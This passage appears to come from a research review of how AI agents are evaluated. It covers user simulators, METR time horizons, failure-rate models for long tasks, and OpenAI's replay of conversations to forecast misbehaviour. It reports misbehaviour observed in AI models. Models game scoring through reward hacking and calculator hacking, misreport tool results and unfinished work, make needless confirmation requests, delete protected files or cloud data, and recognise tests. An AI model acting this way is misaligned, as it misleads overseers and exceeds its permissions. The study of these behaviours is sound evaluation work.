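The best evidence on whether simulated users rank agents as real users do comes from outside customer service. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, ranked nine agents that build things such as web apps and games for users. They based one ranking on real users' reactions in about 1,000 sessions per agent, and others on six simulators' reactions in replays of 351 sessions. The simulator that agreed best with real users had a Kendall's τ (a measure of agreement between rankings) of 0.67, which means that, barring ties, it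 put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the same order as real users did. The simulator with the best overall score had a τ of 0.44, which means it matched real users on 26 pairs.

The true agreement could be lower still, because the same language model classified the reactions of real and simulated users, so any bias it has would affect both rankings. In one example, a simulated user called the result "perfect" when one agent delivered a logo and banner, and also when another delivered only prompts for making them. When Zhou, Hsu and colleagues told some simulated users to favour a particular agent, the agents' ranks changed, but three existing sets of checks on simulators failed to detect the favouritism.

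### Attempts to calibrate the customer

Instructing a model to behave more like a person made it resemble human users less overall in one test. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%, but expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%. The resemblance score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error grew from 18 to 29 points.

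Seshadri and colleagues tried a narrower instruction, to use polite expressions at most once or twice per conversation. This removed about a quarter to a third of the calibration error for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indian and Kenyan participants, but slightly increased it for speakers of Standard American English and for Nigerians. Giving the simulated customer a typical name and a home city reduced the error for India by 7.9 points, raised it for Kenya by 8.6 and hardly changed it for Nigeria. With five runs of 18 tasks, chance could account for part of these changes.

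A more ambitious way to simulate users is to train a model on real conversations. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that assistants score substantially lower with user models trained this way, and takes this as a sign that cooperative simulators hide weaknesses. On τ-bench, the agent also succeeded less often with the four specially trained models than with people. But Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions. One model sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent. A lower success rate is therefore not evidence that a simulated customer is more realistic.

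*Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) trains a model to produce representations of individual users and scores the resulting conversations with a language-model judge. The judge agreed with human labels 80.5% of the time when its scores for two simulations differed by one point. These scores measure how closely the simulated user resembles the original one, but they do not establish how well the simulation predicts an agent's success.

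None of these attempts closed the gap for everyone. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people do a smaller set of the same tasks. Those paired results could also correct the simulated success rate, as SureSim does for robot arms. Each agent would need its own trials with people, because the correction depends on how customers react to that agent.

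### Role-players and faulty tasks

The people in both studies were playing a role, which may have lowered the agent's success rate. Unlike real customers, they were following instructions, and a participant who misread them could ask for the wrong thing. Such mistakes may account for some of the failures that Seshadri and colleagues attributed to the customer.

Role-playing can also make people easier to serve than real customers. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated customers with real purchase records and found that they differed mainly for people who ended up not buying. It points out that the customer in τ-bench cannot give up its goal. The human participants in Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study also had assigned goals, so comparing them with simulated customers can't reveal how customers who are free to give up would behave differently. The study also discarded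 conversations when a language model judged that the participant hadn't played the role or answered the survey properly, which may have removed some of the most difficult customers.

The benchmark also has faults. Yao and colleagues examined 40 of GPT-4o's failures and traced four to errors or ambiguities in the simulated customer's instructions, which they then fixed. A later audit by Zhu and colleagues (2025) found further problems with the tasks and the scoring. These faults affect the success rates more than the comparison between people and simulators, because both did the same tasks. *UserProxyBench* (2026) found that in nearly a quarter of successful conversations on τ-bench tasks, the simulated customer had broken its own instructions, for example by giving a phone number before the agent asked for it. The agent then gets credit without showing that it would have asked.

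In the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, participants and the scoring program often disagreed about whether the agent had succeeded. The participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that the program scored 0 to be successful, and a third of those it scored 1 to be failures or only partial successes. A customer may be happy with a refund that the company's rules forbid, so the participants' judgement can't simply replace the program's. But a company that wants to predict customer satisfaction would need to measure it separately, even if its simulated customers behaved exactly like people.

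## Predicting long jobs from short tasks

τ-bench conversations are short, but companies also want language-model agents to take on jobs that would keep a person busy for hours or days, such as moving a large program to a new database. Running a job like that hundreds of times is slow and expensive, so developers would like to predict the result from shorter tasks.

The simplest prediction treats the job as H steps, each of which succeeds with probability r whatever happened before. If every step has to succeed, the job succeeds with probability

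r^H

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right (r = 0.99) would complete 90% of ten-step jobs, 37% of 100-step jobs and 0.004% of 1,000-step jobs. If ε = 1 − r, the two-state machine's chance of still working after H steps is the same as the agent's chance of completing an H-step job. Short tests alone can't establish that r stays the same later in a job, but some longer runs are available to check this.

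### A half-life for agents

What counts as one step is often unclear for an agent that writes software. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) instead measures a task by the minutes a person would need to do it, and proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each of those minutes. Each agent then has a half-life. With a half-life of one hour, it completes half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

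Ord's data came from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Pay skilled people to attempt each task, and take the geometric mean of their successful times. For some tasks, use an expert's estimate instead.
2. Run the agent six times on each task.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human time.
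4. Find the human time at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The results are the agent's 50% and 80% *time horizons*. The fitted curve is

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, unlike the horizon in the earlier sections, which counts steps. An agent with a two-hour time horizon doesn't work for two hours, and METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

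If an agent's failure rate is constant, its 80% horizon should be log 0.8 / log 0.5 = 0.32 of its 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) reported 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25. METR later gave Anthropic's 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours" and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, a ratio of at most 0.19. Agents therefore fail more often on short tasks than their 50% horizons would suggest under a constant failure rate.

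Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate in February 2026. He had been persuaded by Gus Hamilton, who fitted the same data with a curve from survival analysis, the Weibull distribution:

success rate = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. Hamilton found that κ was around 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. Ord concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail per minute once it has survived the first part of a task.

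### Easy and hard tasks of the same length

The same curve can arise even if the failure rate never changes within a task. Suppose the agent has a half-life of 50 hours on the half of tasks that suit it and one hour on the rest. Over all tasks, the 80% horizon is 43 minutes and the 50% horizon is about 4 hours 10 minutes, a ratio of 0.17. The failure rate seems to fall with length because most of the successes on long tasks come from the tasks that suit the agent.

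In METR's data, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that we can't determine from a curve like METR's whether an agent's failure rate falls during a task. If the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for Mythos Preview, the curve is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises during each task, depending on how much difficulty varies between tasks.

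Repeated runs of the same task can help to separate these explanations. If the failure rate is constant, completing a task four times in a row is as hard as completing one similar task that is four times as long. The task length, in human time, at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four runs should then be a quarter of its ordinary 50% horizon. If failures concentrate late in a task, shortening the task removes more of the risk, so the reduction should be smaller. Zhao cites a 2026 study by Merlet Echavarría that measured this reduction on METR's data and found average factors of 2.33 and 2.39 on two versions of the task suite. Both are well below four, which suggests that the failure rate *rises* during a task, the opposite of Ord's revised conclusion.

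Zhao's own analysis compares pairs of runs. Using only runs started at different times, it excludes a constant or falling average rate with 95% confidence for each of the five strongest models in the older data. The result is weaker in the newer data. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, the results were inconclusive for all ten of the strongest models. The analysis also assumes that runs are independent once the task is fixed, that difficulty varies equally among short and long tasks, and that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one. This last assumption can't be tested with METR's data because METR never observed the same task at two lengths. If it is wrong, the results may just mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people.

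The choice of curve matters most when a company needs high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, a constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon of 14 minutes, while a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 gives 50 seconds. According to Ord, Hamilton's Weibull fit puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the METR curve's estimate, and the data don't show which is right. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

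### Above 16 hours

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In June 2026 it published estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but said they were not robust. So for the strongest agents of 2026, a 50% horizon is partly an extrapolation from tasks shorter than the ones the company cares about.

METR also lists reasons why its horizons may not apply to ordinary work. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, with clear success criteria that a program can check. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their scores dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. The human times come from people who were new to the task, so an employee who knows the project would often be faster. A 16-hour horizon is therefore closer to two days' work by a new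 contractor than by an experienced colleague.

In METR's sense, a long task is one in which later work depends on earlier work, such as debugging a system where each fix reveals a new problem. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task.

### Experiments that vary the length

METR's tasks differ in many ways besides length. Several experiments in 2026 controlled length more directly.

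In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) built 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, divided equally among four ranges of the time a person would need. They ran ten open models three times on each task with each of two control programs, for 23,392 episodes in total. With the simpler control program, the average success rate was 76.3% on tasks of up to five minutes, 59.8% and 50.5% in the next two ranges, and 52.1% on tasks of two hours or more.

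| Model | Up to 5 minutes | 2 hours or more |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 66.7% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 82.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 54.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.7% | 55.6% |

The short tasks separated strong models from weak ones. Over all ten models, the rank correlation between scores on the shortest and longest tasks was about 0.8. But the short tasks were a poor guide to choosing between models with similar scores. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest score on short tasks and came fourth on the longest ones. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B were one point apart on short tasks and 20 points apart on the longest.

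Khanal and colleagues report that success fell faster than independent steps would predict, but they assume that tasks of 30 to 120 minutes have only four times as many steps as tasks of up to five minutes. The longer tasks take people at least six times as long. A constant failure rate per human minute would predict a far steeper fall than they found. An agent that completes 76% of five-minute tasks would complete less than 1% of two-hour tasks, whereas the models averaged 52%.

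Human time is a poor measure of task length for some of this work. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may take an agent only four to eight actions, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same human length. Averaged over the models, the score for partly completed software tasks fell from 0.90 to 0.44 between the shortest and longest tasks, but the score for document tasks fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. The experiment also capped how much text a model could process in each episode, which may have cut off some long runs that would have succeeded.

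Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, counted steps directly. Nine models did four artificial tasks of 2 to 32 steps, in 10,664 runs. One task was to update account balances, and another was to follow a hidden chain of links by inspecting one link at a time. The formula r^H fitted better than a straight line or a sudden drop in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task.

The exceptions matter when extrapolating from short tests. On the hidden chain, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in every run of two or four steps and in 87% of eight-step runs. If the steps were independent, its success rate at 16 steps would have been 0.87², or 76%, but it was 13%. The reported rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 runs per length. Even with so few runs, a difference this large is very unlikely to be chance.

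Mittal also found that the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Agents rarely recovered after their first error, so many later steps were wrong only because an earlier one was. The drop therefore doesn't establish that new mistakes become more likely as a run goes on.

Averaging across tasks can also distort a forecast. Mittal reports an average reliability of 0.61 per step and forecasts 42% success on eight-step tasks. But 0.61⁸ is about 2%. The 42% could be an average over combinations of model and task, some nearly perfect and some very unreliable, in which case it would not describe any particular agent.

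In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, HORIZON, by lengthening tasks from existing benchmarks. They either added necessary steps to a task or joined several tasks into one. They define a task's length as the smallest number of actions that would complete it, so repeating a failed action doesn't make a task longer. For instance, buying headphones under a price limit on a website takes eight actions. They collected over 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 in web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robotics.

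Success held fairly steady over the first added subtasks, then dropped sharply. The drop came very early in web tasks and later in operating-system and database tasks. Independent steps with a constant success rate r can't produce this shape, because r^H falls fastest at the start. A mix of easy and hard tasks can't explain it either, since an average of such curves also falls fastest at the start. Either the later subtasks were harder in themselves or the agent had become worse at them by the time it reached them.

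### Errors in the agent's own history

An agent may get worse during a job because it reads its own earlier mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a simple task in which each answer builds on a running value, edited the histories to contain different shares of wrong answers, and compared accuracy at the same turn. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarking the Residual* that accuracy was higher after histories with fewer wrong answers. The histories had the same length and format, so the errors caused the difference.

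This breaks the assumption of independent steps in a way that short tests can easily miss. An agent that makes one mistake in 100 steps will usually finish a ten-step test without one. In a 1,000-step job, it will do most of its work with earlier mistakes in its history, and it may be less reliable under those conditions. The expert's recordings in imitation learning similarly include few situations that follow a mistake.

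Mistakes also persist in the files an agent changes. ChainSWE, a benchmark by Peng and colleagues, has 100 sequences of bugs, and in each sequence an agent fixes one bug after another in the same program. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when all the earlier ones had been repaired correctly for them, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own repairs. In one set of runs, agents failed 663 times on bugs after the first in a sequence, and 318 of those failures were on bugs that the same agents could fix in a correctly repaired program.

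Shortening the history does not reliably help. In Mittal's experiment, success fell faster with length when the model saw only a shortened history and a summary of the current state. The shortened version may have left out something the model needed. In another benchmark, SWE-Marathon, all 71 runs that condensed their history partway through failed, while 8.9% of the others succeeded. Peng and colleagues point out that condensing may have caused these failures or may have been more common in runs that were already going badly.

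### Predicting the whole from its stages

Peng and colleagues propose a way to measure how much worse an agent does on a whole job than its short-task record suggests:

1. Divide the job into stages before testing, each with its own check. For a software change, the stages might be finding the bug, changing the data model, updating the interface and passing the final tests.
2. Start the agent at each stage from a *checkpoint*, with the earlier stages already completed and with a specified history and budget. Measure its success rate qᵢ there.
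3. Multiply these rates to predict success at the whole job.
4. Run the same agent on the whole job and compare.

They call the result the *horizon residual*:

residual = ln(predicted success rate / observed success rate)

If an agent completes each of four repairs 80% of the time, the predicted rate for all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If it completes the whole job only 10% of the time, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10) = 1.41, so it succeeds about a quarter as often as predicted. A residual of zero would mean the job is hard only because it has four chances to fail. A negative residual could mean the agent notices and corrects earlier mistakes when it does the whole job.

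Evaluators must multiply the stage success rates within each job before averaging across jobs. If an agent completes both stages of half its jobs and neither stage of the others, each stage has an average success rate of 50%. Multiplying those averages predicts that the agent will complete 25% of its jobs, but it actually completes 50%.

With 50 runs of each repair and 50 of the whole job, Peng and colleagues' formula gives a 95% interval of about 1.7 to 9.8 for the factor of four. The whole-job runs contribute 90% of the variance because only about five of them succeed, so testing each repair more often would narrow the interval only slightly.

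A positive residual also doesn't identify its cause. The agent may have been distracted by a long history, broken a file in an early stage or lost track of the goal. The test may also have created the difference. A checkpoint can reveal which part of the program matters, which the agent has to find out for itself in the real job. The separate stages may together get a larger budget than the whole job, and an unreliable check can produce a residual by itself. Peng and colleagues cite an audit in which the automatic tests inherited from software projects disagreed with a reviewing agent on 32.4% of runs.

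Comparing the success rate at each stage of the whole job with qᵢ shows where the extra failures appear, but their cause may be in an earlier stage. For example, a bad change to the data model may go unnoticed until the final tests. To find the cause, the developer has to change one condition at a time, such as by clearing the history but keeping the files, and then measure the stages and the whole job again.

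Existing benchmarks suggest that the residual can be large. In SWE-Milestone, agents scored about 80% or more on separate stages of software projects when they started each stage from a correct version, but the best score was 38% when they worked continuously. These are scores for individual stages, and nobody has yet combined them into a prediction for a whole project. Peng and colleagues did not test the method they propose, and they found no earlier study that had carried out all its parts.

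The method can forecast a new job only if the residual carries over from jobs the developer has already run in full. If the predicted success rate from a new job's stages is 60% and success is again four times rarer than predicted, the forecast is 15%. That is reasonable for another job of the same type and length. The residual for a job ten times longer is unknown, and Qwen2.5-72B's drop from 87% to 13% between eight and 16 steps suggests that it can't safely be guessed from shorter runs.

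### Success at the task and conduct along the way

All these rates measure how often agents finish their tasks. An agent can finish a task and still delete a file it had no permission to touch, or fail without doing any harm. METR looks for *reward hacking*, in which an agent exploits the scoring instead of doing the work, and rescores runs where necessary, but a time horizon doesn't measure how often an agent breaks other rules.

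The two can also change differently as jobs get longer. A longer job gives an agent more opportunities to break a rule, even if the chance at each step stays the same. Better agents may break more rules per job simply because they keep working longer, while a weak agent that gets stuck after 16 steps has little opportunity to do damage.

The chance of failure at each step may also rise as a job gets longer. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that was told early in a task not to modify sensitive system files and later deleted one, although the instruction was still in its context. They also describe a case from another study, in which an email agent was told never to answer messages from outside the organisation but answered one after hundreds of turns of routine correspondence. These cases are good evidence that an agent can follow a rule for a long time and then break it. Wang and colleagues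 classify this kind of forgetting as rare in short tasks, but they don't report the rate of violations at each task length, so the cases don't show how often it happens.

Khanal and colleagues counted a "meltdown" when an agent's choice of tools over a few steps became unusually varied, which may look like misconduct but isn't. DeepSeek V3's meltdown rate rose from 4% of the shortest tasks to 19% of the longest. But it was also among the most successful models on those tasks, and using many tools in quick succession can be a sensible way to do complicated work.

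To measure how an agent's conduct changes over a long job, a tester could give the agent the same rule and the same opportunity to break it at step 10 in some runs and at step 1,000 in others. Comparing the two violation rates would show whether the agent becomes more likely to break the rule at a given opportunity, apart from having more opportunities in a long job. If violations are rare, the tester would need many runs at each step, by the rule of three.

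## Forecasting misbehaviour by replaying past conversations

A company that replaces one chat model with another already has a large set of realistic test situations, namely the conversations people had with the old model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI replays these conversations with a new model to forecast how often it will misbehave. They call the method *deployment simulation*:

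1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the list, and add them.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind and count the share of replies it flags. These shares are the forecasts.
5. After the release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare.

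Suppose a user asked the old model for a train time and then for a cheaper ticket. The new model gets the first question, the old model's answer and the second question, and writes its own reply. The grader might then check whether the reply reports a search that never took place.

The grader is a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, that checks for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine concern the tested model's conduct, such as claiming to have finished work it hasn't done. OpenAI uses the same grader before and after the release, so the comparison tests how well OpenAI can forecast the *grader's* verdicts. If the grader misses some form of deception in the simulation, it will probably miss it in real use too, and the two rates will still agree.

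Williams and colleagues tested the method on successive versions of GPT-5 in ChatGPT. They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. They left out enterprise accounts, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to this use of their data, so the forecasts don't cover that traffic.

### Forecasts and outcomes

The table shows seven of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. The old rate is the real rate for the previous model, GPT-5.2.

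| Behaviour | Old rate | Forecast | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Claiming unfinished work as complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

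In *calculator hacking*, a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was 21 times too low.

Before a launch, a developer mainly wants to know which kinds of misbehaviour will become more common. OpenAI's existing test covers nine of the categories and uses *challenging prompts*, which are real conversations that earlier models handled badly. Over three releases, the real rates in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%).

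Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. None of the models gave an unsafe answer to the prompts on that topic, so the test predicted no change. Without these three cases, the simulation was right nine times out of ten and the prompts seven, a difference too small to mean much. Over all 27 changes, large and small, the simulation was right 20 times and the prompts 16 times.

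The simulation can correctly predict whether a behaviour will become more or less common from one model to the next even when its estimated rates are wrong, because errors that affect both simulated models cancel out in the comparison. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, for example, the simulated rate of harassment rose from 27.5 to 38.6 per 100,000, while the real rate rose from 32.0 to 70.4.

Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of predicted and real rates, over 60 combinations of category and release. But some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others, which raises the correlation, just as pooling easy and hard robot tasks does. For GPT-5.4, their published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that every old rate would continue. The median error for both is a factor of roughly 1.5.

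A statistical test of the two sets of forecasts found no overall advantage for the simulation (p = 0.66). The test scored each forecast by the probability it had assigned to the number of cases that later occurred. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but it lost more on fabricated facts and calculator hacking than it gained elsewhere.

This test's history makes the result look fragile. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes. The new forecasts scored slightly better on average than the old rates (p = 0.20). The team later found that it had entered the old rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. With the error corrected, the new forecasts scored slightly worse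 on average than the old rates.

The simulation also scored better than estimates based on the challenging prompts (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't count this as confirmation, because they had corrected an error in the estimates after seeing the outcomes. With the forecasts made before the release, p was 0.13.

They point out that the simulation did better than the old rates where it mattered most, coming closer in eight of the 11 categories whose real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But a developer can't know before the release which categories will change this much. Using the old rates also amounts to forecasting no change, which is bound to do badly on categories selected because their rates changed.

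A fairer comparison selects categories by the size of the predicted change. In five categories, the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from the old real rate by at least a factor of two. The real rate moved in the predicted direction in three of them and in the opposite direction in the other two, fabricated facts and calculator hacking. So a large predicted change is a good reason to investigate, but weak evidence that the change will happen.

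The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has had one success. Williams and colleagues found that a simulation would have revealed calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before that model's release. The behaviour was fairly common, and they tested the search on it only in retrospect.

They also searched the real GPT-5.4 conversations and found nothing new. A behaviour with a true rate of 2.9 per 100,000 would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If the search catches every behaviour that appears at least ten times, it has probably missed none with a rate above 2.9 per 100,000, but one success isn't enough to establish that the search is that reliable.

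### Where the errors came from

A replay can go wrong because the simulated conditions differ from the real ones. For instance, the software that runs the model may have different settings, or a web search may return different pages. Williams and colleagues call this error *environment fidelity*.

The replayed conversation openings can also differ from those in the new model's own conversations. People may bring new kinds of request to a new model, and the earlier replies in each replayed opening come from the old model.

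After the release, one can separate these errors by running the new model in the simulator on openings from its own real conversations. For each category this gives three rates:

- A: the new model in the simulator, with old openings (the forecast)
- B: the new model in the simulator, with new openings
- C: the new model in real use

A and B differ only in the openings, and B and C only in the environment. The errors multiply:

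A/C = (A/B) × (B/C)

If the old openings halve a behaviour's frequency and the simulator doubles it, the two errors cancel and the forecast is right by accident.

For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. The worst forecast, for calculator hacking, was off by a factor of 21. With a perfect environment, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator hacking error. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the environment's software and the version used in ChatGPT, and they have since fixed it. Calculator hacking also depends on the browser tool, so it may be particularly sensitive to such differences.

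The openings mattered less, probably because the product stayed the same and the two models were released only a few months apart. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls the result good news, since engineers can improve a simulator more easily than they can predict what users will do. But the result is weak evidence about a release that changes what people use the model for. Misbehaviour rates also typically varied more from week to week within one release than they changed between releases, although this comparison is less clear because OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during this time. Because of this variation, Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent openings.

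In the simulation lemma, the environment error corresponds to the per-step model error ε. The lemma has no term for the openings because it assumes that the real and simulated runs start in the same state. For a single reply, the predicted and real rates can differ by at most d + ε, where d is the total variation distance between the distributions of old and new openings. As with rare car crashes, this bound is too loose to be useful, because even a d + ε of 0.001 allows an error larger than the real rate in 15 of the 20 categories.

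### One reply at a time

Like a branched rollout, a replay starts from a recorded situation and ends early. Here it ends after one reply, so the simulator's errors can't build up over a conversation.

In a replay, the new model always continues from the old model's replies, so the replay doesn't test how the new model's own replies would affect the rest of the conversation. Suppose the new model flatters users slightly more than the old one. A lonely user might respond by confiding in it more, and after 30 replies the conversation might be quite different from any the old model had.

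Compounding seems to be a modest problem for ordinary chat with two similar models, though the evidence is indirect. Replacing the old openings with ones from GPT-5.4's real conversations, which contain its own earlier replies, changed the rates by a factor of at most about 2.5. Preliminary experiments with several simulated replies didn't improve the forecasts much.

Pre-release tests may miss more failures in agents that work for hours. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reports that a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use. The existing pre-release tests had missed these failures, and OpenAI paused access to the model while it built new tests and safeguards.

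### Coding agents with simulated tools

A coding agent's reply may involve hundreds of tool calls that read files, run programs or contact other computers. OpenAI can't let an unreleased model repeat this work on live systems, because the model might do the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI also can't fully recreate the files, websites and services as they were during the original conversation.

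Williams and colleagues instead had another language model produce the tools' responses. To make them realistic, they gave it

- the original run, so that an identical call can get an identical answer, including any error message;
- a copy of the program's files from that time, in which it can execute commands;
- a database of past tool calls and responses;
- read-only access to network services.

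They tried this on about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by the company's employees. The original runs used GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 repeated the last part of each. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw the original and simulated versions in random order and had to pick the real one. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would choose wrong half the time. This one picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had none of this extra information, and 49.5% when the simulator had all of it.

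A judge can show that the distributions of real and simulated runs differ, but not that they are the same. If it identifies the real run 88.4% of the time, the total variation distance between them must be at least about 0.52. If it does no better than chance, the distance might be zero, or the judge might have failed to detect a difference that another model would detect. Real and simulated runs can also look equally plausible but differ in how often an agent deletes the wrong file.

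Comparing the rates of misbehaviour is therefore more informative. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own runs with simulated tools, the rates were close to those in real use, and OpenAI describes them as just about within the error bars. But even though the simulation covers only one reply, errors in the simulated tool responses can compound, because an agent makes many tool calls within that reply.

OpenAI has continued to use the method. In the system card it published with GPT-5.6, it reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took more severity 3 actions in simulated coding work than GPT-5.5 did. These are actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size in real internal use. This supports the method, but it isn't a clean test of a forecast, because some of the replayed openings came from internal use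 of an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI reports in the same card that it had changed its simulator too much to check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 fairly, so that release added nothing to the method's track record. Developers can avoid this problem by keeping a copy of the old simulator and grader until they have checked the forecasts.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags of severity 3 or higher, and Sol received 73. If the flags are independent, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 69% because of chance alone. The simulation could also account for some of the reduction. The judge picked Astra's simulated runs as real 42.6% of the time, and references to being tested were more common in Astra's reasoning than in the original runs. OpenAI treats the result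 as a signal about internal use, not as a measure of how Astra will behave for customers.

In a later post on measuring alignment, OpenAI warns that inconsistent tool responses can reveal a simulation even when the task comes from real use. It concludes that developers have to keep improving the simulated tools and checking the results against live use. A simulator good enough for one model may be inadequate for the next.

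### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. One public collection, WildChat, contains about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to have their chats published.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Their forecasts of misbehaviour were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but too unreliable for choosing between two models on a single category.

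*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. The correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Replaying WildChat conversations also revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, at a rate similar to the real one, even though OpenAI released that model about a year and a half after the last conversation.

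Sheahan and Carroll report that prediction errors were about 37 times as large in six categories that involve tools or longer tasks, such as lying about tool results, as in the other categories. A few extreme cases probably account for much of this gap, because the average error over all eight categories of misaligned conduct was only a factor of 3.6. The weaker predictions are unsurprising, since about two thirds of the conversations they sampled have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

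Outside researchers usually can't see a model's reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned conduct grew only from 3.6 to 4.0. Predictions of how often a model hides its uncertainty worsened most, as one would expect, since that behaviour depends on how the model's reasoning differs from what it tells the user.

They also ranked 15 models from four companies by how often an OpenAI model judged their replies to be misaligned. For the 11 models in both rankings, the order agreed almost perfectly with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. This agreement can't confirm that either ranking matches real use, because it only compares two tests. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may mostly reflect common faults, such as made-up facts, rather than the rare and serious ones Petri was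 built to find.

### One failure in ten million

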